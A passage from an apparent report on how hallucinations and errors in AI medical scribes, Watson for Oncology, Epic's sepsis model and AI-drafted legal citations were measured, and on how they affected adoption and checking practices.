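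That leaves the clinician to catch invented sentences. Nabla requires clinicians to review the note soon after the visit, but told the Associated Press that this requirement could change. Nabla also said that users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue in 9 million visits. But users can report only the inventions they notice, and a tired doctor may not remember whether a patient mentioned feeling unsteady.

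Nabla argued that keeping every recording by default would raise more ethical and privacy problems than it solved, and some patients share the concern. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California lawmaker, told the Associated Press that she had refused to let a health network share the audio of her child's appointment with outside companies. A hospital could instead keep recordings of a small random sample of visits, with consent, and compare the notes with the audio. That would give it an error rate for its own patients, although those who refused might differ from those who agreed. Recordings that clinicians choose to save are less useful for measuring this rate, because clinicians may mostly save visits that already seem doubtful.

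### What a clinic would lose by stopping

Clinicians notice the benefit of an AI scribe every day. Nabla, which sells one, reports that clinicians at the University of Toledo's health system completed their records faster during an eight-week trial. Bruce (2026) reports in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* that Jefferson's users of AI scribes reduced the time they spent on records after hours by up to 16.6%. That figure is the best result at Jefferson, but even a smaller saving is obvious to a doctor who would otherwise be typing at home.

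The harm from an invented sentence falls mainly on the patient and may go unnoticed. In court, opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's citations, but nobody has a similar reason to look for false sentences in a medical note. The bioethicist Vardit Ravitsky told Healthcare Brew that it is unsettled, both legally and ethically, whether the developer, the hospital or the clinician is responsible for such errors.

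Most doctors would therefore have reason, from their own experience, to keep using the software, even if the error rate were worrying for patients as a whole. Nabla's latest figures work out to about 400 visits a year per clinician. Nobody has published how many notes contain a harmful invention that the clinician missed, but suppose it were one in 1,000. An average clinician would unknowingly sign such a note about once every two and a half years, while Nabla's customers together would sign about 40,000 a year.

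## Measured errors of AI scribes and physicians' use of AI

On 4 November 2024, nine days after the Associated Press story about Nabla, a large academic health system in California began a randomised trial of AI scribes. Over the next two years, researchers and a government auditor also measured how often such tools make errors in notes. Doctors and hospitals could therefore have used AI less, or checked it more, because of these figures and not only because of the story.

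### A randomised trial of two scribes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (*NEJM AI*, 2025) reports the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual way of writing notes, and followed them until 3 January 2025.

| Outcome | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on notes, compared with usual care | −1.7% | −9.5% |
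| Burnout and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better), compared with usual care | +2.83 | +2.69 |
| Task load (0 to 400), compared with usual care | −39.9 | −31.7 |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4), compared with usual care | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Share of visits in which physicians used the tool | 33.5% of 24,696 | 29.5% of 23,653 |
| How often physicians noticed clinically significant inaccuracies (five-point scale) | 2.7 | 2.8 |

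Nabla's time saving was statistically significant, but DAX's was not. Both groups reported less burnout, though Nabla's effects on task load and exhaustion narrowly missed significance. DAX users felt better without saving a detectable amount of time, perhaps because they could pay more attention to the patient, or because they expected the tool to help, since everyone knew which group they were in. The participants may also have been keener on AI than most doctors. According to *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the paper, the researchers recruited them through referrals from leaders and departmental emails.

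Physicians said they "occasionally" found clinically significant inaccuracies. They used a scribe in about 15,000 visits during the two-month trial, which recorded one adverse event, which was mild. That is reassuring about obvious harm, but an unnoticed error in a record may not hurt anyone until long after the trial.

The random assignment also allows a rough check on whether the Associated Press story affected doctors' use of Nabla. If the story had made these doctors wary of Nabla in particular, they would probably have used it less than DAX and perhaps noticed more errors. They used it in slightly fewer visits but rated errors about equally common in both. However, the two products differ in other ways, and doctors alarmed by the story might have distrusted both scribes or declined to take part. The trial is therefore evidence only against a large effect specific to Nabla.

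### Human notes and AI notes

In April 2026 the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a comparison of AI scribes and clinicians by researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes for qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The human notes scored higher in every case. For a patient with back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes averaged 20.3, The Hospitalist reports.

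Some of the recordings were difficult on purpose. According to NEJM Clinician, two included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. The scoring scale is also less reliable than it looks. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note on the original version of the scale were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07). Noisy scoring is unlikely to favour the humans in all five cases, but it makes the size of the gap uncertain. The clinicians may also have written more carefully for a study than they would at the end of a busy day.

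The researchers advised clinicians to review and edit AI notes as drafts. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, said in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that reviewing now takes up the time the tools had saved. When one of her patients said she could try to eat more meat for protein, the scribe recorded her as a vegetarian. Nabla users in the *NEJM AI* trial still saved time overall, even with any reviewing they did. A review thorough enough to catch errors like the one Andrews described might take longer.

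### Why error rates run from 1% to over 25%

*Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial scribes and a free one on recordings of 14 simulated visits. Two clinical experts had listed the key facts each note should contain, such as medications and examination findings. On average, 26.3% of these facts were missing or wrong. The free tool's rate was 46.1%, and without it the average would have been about 21%.

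About three quarters of the errors were omissions, which are hard to catch because the physician has to remember something that isn't on the page. Two clinicians rated an average of three errors per visit as capable of causing moderate or severe harm. In the worst error, a doctor had ordered immediate hospital admission and antibiotics for a patient with pneumonia and sepsis, but the free tool wrote that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would wait until tests confirmed an infection.

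The notes contained 16.4 errors on average, but only roughly three per visit came from mishearing, because about a fifth of the errors in the transcripts reached the notes. Most errors probably arose when the software condensed the transcript into a note, so better speech recognition alone wouldn't remove them.

The figure of about 1% comes from a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47% of the sentences contained hallucinations, and that 44% of these could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Other researchers assessed whole notes instead of sentences. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot by Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), 31 physicians rated 356 drafts of their own notes. Fox and colleagues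 examined 565 notes from three commercial scribes.

| What the researchers counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the note with a hallucination | 1.47% | Asgari and colleagues |
| Sentences in the transcript that the note wrongly left out | 3.45% | Asgari and colleagues |
| Notes with an error that posed a serious or imminent risk | 2.5% | Taylor and colleagues |
| Notes with a hallucination | 11.5% | Taylor and colleagues |
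| Notes with an accidental omission | 18% | Taylor and colleagues |
| Key clinical facts that were missing or wrong | 26.3% | Anderson and colleagues |
| Notes with at least one error that survived a strict review | 31.3% | Fox and colleagues |

Low error rates per sentence add up over a note, as they did over Whisper's ten-second segments. At 1.47% per sentence, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain a hallucination if the errors were independent. A company and its critics could therefore quote very different error rates for the same software.

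The error rate also depends on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues had an AI model search the notes for possible errors, then asked two other AI models to reject each one if they could defend doing so. A third settled disagreements. In a sample of 115 notes, 27.8% had at least one error that remained after this review. The researchers then gave one of the reviewing models the same suspected errors and told it to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, which raised the share of notes with an error to 96.5%.

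Neither figure is the true rate, but the strict one probably leaves out many real errors. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 errors that had survived review, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. The two also looked at 13 suspected errors that the AI reviewers had considered important but rejected, and judged all of them genuine. But the scribes had no access to patient records, which in a clinic would often supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the strict rate for the full set of notes from 31.3% to 24.8%.

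Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison in which raters judged that 31% of AI notes contained hallucinations, as did 20% of the notes physicians had written for the same visits. A company that sells an AI scribe ran the comparison, so it had an interest in the result. Still, a hospital needs the physicians' error rate as well as the AI's to tell how much worse its records would become.

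### The Ontario audit

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, had test results for AI scribes when it approved 20 vendors. Doctors may also buy from vendors that are not on the approved list. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the agency sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated appointments. The bidders ran the recordings through their software and returned the notes, which medical professionals assessed.

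All 20 approved vendors had submitted notes with errors. Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine made things up, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses, and referrals or blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six missed them in both.

These percentages are shares of vendors, not of notes. If each vendor submitted one note per recording, the 60% of vendors that recorded a wrong drug did so in 12 to 24 of the 40 notes, or 30% to 60%. Two recordings are too few to estimate how often the products fail in practice. The test may also have understated their errors, because the evaluators couldn't see the vendors work, and a vendor could have run a recording several times and sent the best note.

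The errors barely affected which vendors were approved, because accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 available points, while presence in Ontario counted for up to 159. A total of 371 was enough for approval, with no minimum score for accuracy. The average approved vendor scored 405, including 12 for accuracy, so it would have passed even with a zero for accuracy. The evaluators had the results in writing, so forgetting can't explain why the errors had so little influence.

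The auditor's report of May 2026 brought some changes, mostly promises about future purchases. Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that its mandatory requirements already covered them. But it agreed to require results of bias tests and to set minimum scores, which it justified on security and privacy grounds. It said it would consider live demonstrations and explore whether software could make doctors confirm that they had reviewed each note. For existing contracts, it had added a yearly security report. Its replies included no plan to retest the approved scribes or remove any from the list.

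Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* quotes Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, as saying that the errors occurred while officials were testing the scribes, "not actually in operational use with doctors". The errors did occur in testing, but the province approved the products that made them. 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026) reports that Crawford also said practitioners would always review the notes. The auditor had found guidelines telling doctors to review them, but no requirement to confirm that they had.

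Two months later, a group of Ontario doctors who use AI scribes complained in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn* (2026) that news coverage had concentrated on hallucinations. They thought Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' unchecked claims mattered more. The audit probably influenced Supply Ontario because the agency had to answer each recommendation in writing. The AI companies in the broadcasters' audit of news answers had no such obligation, and none announced a change.

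### How many physicians use AI

The American Medical Association announced in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* that 81% of American physicians used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gave 72% for the same survey. Both numbers come from the association's report, where they measure different things.

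| Share of physicians | August 2023 | November 2024 | January–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one use of AI in their practice | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure which AI uses their practice offers | Not an option | 18% | 9% |
| Sum of the two rows above | 38% | 66% | 81% |
| Use AI to document billing codes, charts or visits | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Use AI to summarise research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |

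In the survey, physicians chose which of 17 listed uses of AI, such as summarising research or translating, they currently incorporated into their practice. The report counts the 72% who chose at least one as explicit users. The 81% total also includes physicians who weren't sure what AI their practice offered. The report fairly labels this total "awareness or use", but the press release described all 81% as users. The 2024 figure has the same problem, because the American Medical Association's *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025) presented all 66% as users.

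Adoption rose from 38% to 72%, but the two figures aren't fully comparable. The questionnaire's list of AI uses grew from 15 to 17, and the 2026 results included some people who hadn't finished it. Physicians may also have become better at recognising AI in software they already had.

The documentation row is the closest measure of AI scribe use, though it also covers billing tools. Use rose by eight percentage points in the 15 months to November 2024 and by seven in the following 14 months, so it grew about as fast after the Associated Press story as before it. This is some evidence against a large lasting effect, but a slowdown of a few points could easily go undetected in samples of this size. Most of the jump in overall adoption after 2024 probably came from physicians using AI to summarise research, which has little to do with invented sentences in a patient's record.

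### What physicians say would change their trust

In 2026, the American Medical Association asked physicians what would help bring AI tools into their practice. 88% rated it important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and effectiveness and keep monitoring it, and 86% said the same of assurances about data privacy. Only 44% rated it important that other physicians they knew were using the tool.

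These physicians may not know what influenced them, however, and may cite evidence because it is the more respectable answer. Many of them had also adopted AI while independent studies of its errors were still scarce. In the 2024 survey, 75% rated examples from real-world use as useful for understanding a tool, and 73% said the same of performance figures. This suggests that physicians want both, rather than ignoring statistics or trusting nothing else.

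The surveys give more evidence about what would raise physicians' trust than about what would lower it. Privacy was the only area where more physicians expected AI to do harm (41%) than good. Many more worried about privacy with tools from outside their institution (71%) than with tools it provided (42%). A leak of patient recordings might therefore damage trust more than another sentence invented by an AI scribe, though nobody asked physicians to compare the two.

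Physicians also care about who is responsible for errors. When asked to rank seven possible regulatory actions, 31% put clear liability rules first. With such rules, a physician would know who pays when a scribe fails, though the scribe would be no more accurate. In 2024 the most popular choice was more oversight of AI medical devices, but liability wasn't among the options then, so the change doesn't show that physicians' priorities shifted.

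### Use and checking after the error studies

No visible fall in use followed any of these error studies. The 2026 survey began about three months after Anderson and colleagues published, and it recorded higher use than before. It ended before the *Annals* comparison, the Ontario audit and the work of Fox and colleagues came out, so it can't show a reaction to those. Nabla, at least, reported more clinician users than ever in July 2026.

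As with journalists, surveys that count users would miss physicians who still use AI but use it less often. Physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial had a scribe available all the time but used it in only about a third of visits. They may have reserved it for simple cases, or skipped it when a patient objected or when they doubted it would work well.

There is less evidence about how physicians check AI drafts. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of 17 family physicians, found that they spent a noticeable amount of time editing the software's output before filing it. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot in July and August 2024, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in AI drafts and left 15% of notes unedited. Some of the unedited notes may have been correct and others unread. Neither study compared physicians' habits before and after they learned about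 an error.

That comparison is nevertheless easier to make in medicine than in law or journalism, because the scribe's vendor supplied Taylor and colleagues with the editing figures. Vendors could compare the same figures for the weeks before and after a famous failure or a critical study. A rise in corrections would suggest more checking, provided the drafts had not got worse. But the figures would not show the checking done by a physician who read every line and found nothing to correct.

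## Watson for Oncology and the Epic sepsis model

AI scribes kept gaining users despite a widely read news story and several critical studies, but two older medical systems fared worse. IBM dropped Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, within three years of a news report about its unsafe advice. Epic Systems, which sells patient record software, replaced its model for predicting sepsis after a study found that it missed most cases. Both systems came before ChatGPT, and neither was a language model like it.

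### How Watson recommended treatments

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!* In 2012, IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, agreed to train a version that would advise doctors. Hospital staff typed in a patient's details, and Watson for Oncology listed recommended treatments in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red.

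IBM's executives talked as if Watson had worked out its treatment recommendations from huge amounts of data. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a September 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT that also appeared in Scientific American, explains that about two dozen Sloan Kettering doctors had taught Watson which treatments they preferred, and that it hadn't learned from whether patients lived or died.

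MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, was meanwhile building its own adviser with Watson. According to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*, the hospital spent $62.1 million on a system that never went into use and didn't work with its new patient records. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reports that the hospital also skirted its university's purchasing rules. Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that teaching a machine to read medical records, with their abbreviations and errors, was much harder than anyone had expected. The project failed over cost, management and data, without any widely reported error by Watson.

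### The patient with severe bleeding

In July 2018, STAT reported Watson's famous error in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show*. The documents were slides that IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer had presented to colleagues a year earlier. In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a prominent warning that it can cause fatal bleeding.

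Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendation came from a test and that no real patient had received it. The slides didn't mention harm to any patient, and IBM called the report an out-of-date snapshot, according to HealthExec. The example was still easy to retell, and a competent cancer doctor would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

Several hospitals had already rejected Watson for other reasons before anyone outside IBM read the slides. A Danish hospital found that its doctors agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases and decided not to buy it. Doctors there thought it relied too much on American studies. In South Korea, the national insurance system didn't cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

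In other countries, Watson's recommendations matched doctors' own as much as 96% of the time for some cancers, but doctors then learned little from them. A cancer doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida said that Watson gave him more confidence in a treatment he had already considered, but nothing new. A hospital in Thailand added local guidelines to Watson, but its doctors had little interest in recommendations that repeated their own advice. Watson was most useful in hospitals without cancer specialists. At one in Mongolia, doctors followed its suggestions almost every time.

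IBM charged $200 to $1,000 per patient for Watson, so a hospital with 1,000 cancer patients a year would have paid $200,000 to $1 million. Linking Watson to the hospital's records cost extra, and without the link someone had to type in each case. A doctor at Jupiter told IBM, "We can't use it for most cases."

Bad press alone didn't stop Watson from spreading. STAT counted more than 50 hospitals with agreements to use it in September 2017, and IBM claimed 230 users ten months later, though the two counts may not be comparable. By about 2019, Watson was losing popularity in South Korea, according to Korea Biomedical Review. The decline followed the report about unsafe advice, but by then Korean doctors also had two years of their own experience with Watson. Konyang, a Korean hospital, bought IBM's Watson for Genomics around then, so IBM could still sell products under the Watson name.

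Advisory Board (2021) reports that IBM had discontinued Watson for Oncology by July 2021. According to Ridley's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, IBM agreed in January 2022 to sell its health data business, reportedly for more than $1 billion, but kept the core Watson technology. No single product replaced Watson, though many American physicians now use AI to summarise research.

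The story about the bleeding patient may have scared off some buyers, but it probably hastened Watson's end more than it caused it. Even without the story, Watson would have been an expensive product that many specialists found unnecessary or wrong for their patients.

### How a sepsis score works

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to confuse with other illnesses. Epic released its model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. Every 15 minutes, it took facts from a patient's record, such as vital signs and test results, and estimated the risk as

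risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)),

where each x is one of the facts and each b is a weight that Epic had fitted to past patients. The software showed the result as a score from 0 to 100 and alerted staff when it reached a threshold chosen by the hospital. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but also produces more false alarms.

### The 2021 test

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They applied the model to 38,455 stays at their own hospital, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The researchers measured how well the model's score separated these stays from the rest by the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis has a higher score than one without. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1.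 Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

Tech Brew (2021) told readers that the model was "only correct 63% of the time", which is a different claim. With alerts at a score of 6, the model was right about roughly 80% of stays. A model that never gave an alert would have been right about 93%, because most patients don't get sepsis, and it would have been useless. The counts of alerts and missed cases are more informative. Scaled down to 1,000 stays and rounded, they were:

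| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 774 |

The model therefore missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and seven out of eight patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. Doctors had given all but about five of the 22 correctly flagged patients timely antibiotics anyway, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one patient whom the model might have helped.

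Epic used the same result in its defence. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the model would probably have caught those patients, who numbered 183 across the whole study, when staff might not. Whether 38 alerts is too many depends on how long each check takes and how much an earlier antibiotic helps. Epic also said that the researchers had picked a low threshold and skipped the usual local tuning. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases. Changing the threshold can't improve the area under the curve, which covers all thresholds.

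Much of the gap between the two sets of figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic used billing records and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used clinical criteria and ignored scores that came too late to help. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

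A later study supported this criticism. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before tests or treatment. The model counted antibiotics among its predictors, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. One before-and-after study found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower once alerts began. But Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, warn that staff may simply have started to recognise milder cases.

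### What Epic and hospitals changed

Epic released a new model to customers in 2022. Epic recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients first, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, and adopted an international definition of sepsis. These changes closely addressed the main criticisms. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic said it had begun work in February 2021, four months before the study came out. The study therefore can't have prompted the project unless Epic knew of the results early, but it may have influenced the later work.

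The University of Michigan had also acted before its researchers published, pausing the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that alerts had indeed increased. In the weeks around each health system's first COVID-19 case, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had about a third fewer patients.

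Michigan later turned the old model's alerts back on and used them until it switched to the new model in November 2024. That was more than three years after its own researchers had shown how badly the old model performed. Many other organisations were slower to switch. Epic said in May 2025 that 125 healthcare organisations used the old model and 78 used the new one. By August 2025, 95 used the new model, but more than 100 still used the old one.

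### Tests of the new model

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, including Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same visits. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have had to check between four and eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, compared with between seven and fourteen with the old model.

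Dutta and colleagues ran the new model on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, without showing clinicians the scores. They included emergency patients who went home, which the 2021 study did not, so their results aren't directly comparable with the earlier figures. The table converts both studies' results into approximate numbers per 1,000 visits.

| Health system | Sepsis caught | Sepsis missed | False alarms |
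|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 25 | 16 | 165 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 38 | 26 | 110 |
| Emory, Georgia | 21 | 14 | 60 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 11 | 7 | 40 |
| Mass General Brigham, higher threshold | 18 | 11 | 70 |
| Mass General Brigham, lower threshold | 24 | 5 | 190 |

The last two rows describe the same patients. Lowering the threshold would have caught about six more cases per 1,000 visits, but it would also have caused 120 more false alarms.

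The results for the four health systems somewhat overstate the model's performance. Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic considers the scores unreliable then. That excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. But the new model still worked fairly well before doctors had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis. Neither study tested whether the model saves lives.

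Both studies roughly confirmed Epic's own figures for the new model. Training it on each hospital's patients probably helped, since a model trained elsewhere often performs worse at a new hospital.

### Why the figures had influence

Epic's customers, who had contracts they could cancel, ran the 2021 study. The Michigan researchers tested one product, for which Epic had already published a figure they could contradict. The broadcasters who audited AI news answers also produced an independent error rate and received wide press coverage, but they had no contract to cancel, and their main figure covered four companies.

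The study's results also matched what staff already knew. A nurse who answers eight alerts and finds one case of sepsis sees the error rate directly, whereas a doctor may never notice an invented sentence in a note. The pause at Michigan shows that this experience could change practice before anyone published a figure. The study's own influence is therefore harder to judge, since hospitals that later changed their alerts may have been responding mainly to their nurses.

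The statistic worked partly as a story, because reporters could say in one sentence that a secret formula used in hundreds of hospitals missed two thirds of the cases it was meant to find, and that its maker had claimed otherwise. A contributor to AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes* argues that journalists seized on the study because it seemed to confirm what they believed about AI in medicine after Watson, and overlooked its limitations. If so, Watson's failure made the sepsis figure more newsworthy. But the coverage had no case comparable to that of the man with severe bleeding. Its appeal came from a conflict between a company and its critics, which may have made the number easier to remember than an ordinary error rate, though nobody has tested this.

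A statistic can also change a decision without any publicity. The Danish hospital's 33% figure came from an unpublished study, but the study concerned the hospital's own doctors and the product it was considering, and the hospital had the result when it made its decision.

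## What the cases imply for deploying AI in professional work

The Danish hospital turned Watson down because it had a figure for its own doctors. An organisation that writes documents with AI needs a different figure: the chance that an embarrassing error gets past its checks. Call this chance p for a single document. If errors occur independently, the chance that at least one of n documents contains such an error is

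1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a firm produces 50,000 documents a year with AI and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, the firm should expect five faulty documents a year, and the chance of at least one is 99.3%. If each document has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being faulty, the chance of at least one faulty document in a year is still 39%. To keep that yearly chance below 5%, the firm would need a fault rate of about one in a million.

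These values already take checking into account. If 1% of the firm's drafts contained such an error and its reviewers caught 99% of those errors, p would be 1 in 10,000. Many managers would be pleased with both figures, but the firm would still almost certainly send out a faulty document within the year.

An error in released work becomes a scandal only if an outsider notices it and thinks it worth repeating. If one error in ten became a scandal, the chance of a public failure at the higher p would drop from 99.3% to 39%. Errors also cluster. If faulty documents always came in batches of five, each from one careless employee, the chance of having any in a given year would be about 63%, though the average would still be five.

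### Average errors and recognisable ones

Suppose the firm finds that each year, five of its documents cite an invented case and 500 misdescribe a real one. It can afford one new control. For simplicity, assume that every invented citation becomes public and no misdescription does.

| Control | Documents with an invented case | Documents with a misdescribed case | Chance of a public failure in a year |
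|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 500 | 99.3% |
| Look up every case name | 0 | 500 | 0% |
| Have someone read more of the cited cases | 5 | 250 | 99.3% |

The extra reading removes half of the faulty documents, while looking up the names removes only 1%. However, looking up the names removes the risk of a scandal, which the extra reading does not change.

The case for the extra reading is that clients also lose arguments because of misdescribed cases, whether or not the press reports them. This argument is stronger in medicine, because most of the errors that Anderson and colleagues found in AI scribes' notes were omissions, which make poor news stories but can hide a symptom. A clinic that checked its notes only for bizarre inventions would mostly catch errors its doctors would have noticed anyway.

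A firm should look up the citations first, because this takes only minutes and because recognisable errors do damage beyond the document they appear in. Parents who saw the chatbot Dewey make a strange mistake lost more trust in it than parents who saw it make an equally useless but understandable one. The firm should then divide the rest of its effort according to the harm an error could cause. The danger is that it stops after the lookup, because that is the check everyone wants after the last scandal. A lawyer who sees "citations checked" on a draft may take it to mean that somebody has read the cases.

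### How well automatic checks work

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) measured how much harder the second kind of check is. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them, either by substituting an unrelated case or by changing only the page number. Fourteen set-ups of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models read the cited text and judged whether it supported the point it was cited for. They caught 93% to 100% of the substituted cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They often accepted a wrong page because it discussed the right topic.

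These errors were planted, and Verma doesn't claim they match the ones AI makes in practice. Legal analysts also disagreed with the intended answer for 12% to 16% of the citations they examined, so a few of the apparent misses may have been correct, but the gap is too large for such disagreements to explain.

False alarms are the other difficulty, and they matter more when errors are rare. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest false alarm rate, wrongly flagging 4.1% of good citations, but it caught only 36.5% of the citations that pointed to the wrong page. Suppose a firm files 100,000 citations and 100 of them point to the wrong page. At those rates, the software would find about 37 errors and flag about 4,100 good citations, or roughly 110 false alarms for each error found. By comparison, Epic's old sepsis model gave about seven false alarms for each case it caught.

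Checking whether a case exists is easier, but a failed search doesn't prove that someone invented the case. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in the free database CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false and GPT-5 flagged 25%. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found the same weakness in a checker for academic references. On a second check, 8 of 75 references it had classed as invented were real. When software flags a citation, a person should therefore look for the source, and the software shouldn't delete the citation by itself.

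Automatic checking is still worth having. The software that Liu and colleagues tested also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in briefs written before ChatGPT existed. But the test used short excerpts, typically with two citations each, and GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on almost 30% of them. The longest brief they collected had over 1,000 citations.

Another approach is to link each sentence to the passage that is supposed to support it, so that a reviewer needn't search for the passage. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that does this for scientific manuscripts. It extracts each claim, retrieves the cited paper, finds the relevant passage and proposes a verdict, taking a median of 11 minutes per manuscript. Its verdicts agreed with the reference verdicts 71% of the time, which is too low to replace a reader, but a reader who starts at the right passage has much less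 work. The risk is that a linked sentence will look checked even if nobody has opened the link.

### Why careful readers miss rare errors

Each of these tools passes its doubtful cases to a person, and people are not good at catching errors that look right. *How AI introduces errors into your documents* (Ehrlich, 2026) describes a near miss in a brief that cited one case three times. Ehrlich, an appellate lawyer, had confirmed the first two references. The third came with a short quotation that summed up the court's reasoning accurately, but the AI had made up the words. Ehrlich already thought of the case as verified, and did not check the quotation until just before handing over the brief for filing.

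Ehrlich distinguishes proofreading by recognition, which catches whatever looks wrong, from proofreading by verification, which means leaving the draft and opening the source. Expertise helps with recognition but can hurt verification, because experts mentally complete a plausible legal sentence without noticing. Lawyers who found a quotation themselves used to verify it as they copied it, but with an AI draft somebody has to add that step deliberately. This is one lawyer's account, not an experiment, but it fits what happened at Butler Snow, where a lawyer checked a colleague's additions for grammar and typing errors and missed invented citations.

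The problem is worse when errors are rare. If one draft in 1,000 contains an invented quotation and a reviewer reads 20 drafts a day, the reviewer will see one about every ten weeks. In between, the reviewer finds none, so checking starts to seem unnecessary. A reviewer who misses one also won't find out unless an opposing party or a reader complains.

Software can do most of the checking only for quotations, because it can compare the quoted words exactly with the source. Westlaw's QuickCheck does this for legal briefs. Ehrlich points out that it examines only text inside quotation marks, so it won't warn a lawyer who deletes the marks but keeps a false description of the case.

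A ban on AI-produced quotations, such as the one Ars Technica adopted, is meant to prevent false quotations, and it would have prevented Ehrlich's near miss. But people may ignore a ban, as a Butler Snow partner knowingly ignored the firm's rule requiring permission for AI research. A ban probably works best alongside an exact comparison of quotations with their sources, which catches false quotations whether or not the writer admits to using AI.

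### What audits and pilots can detect

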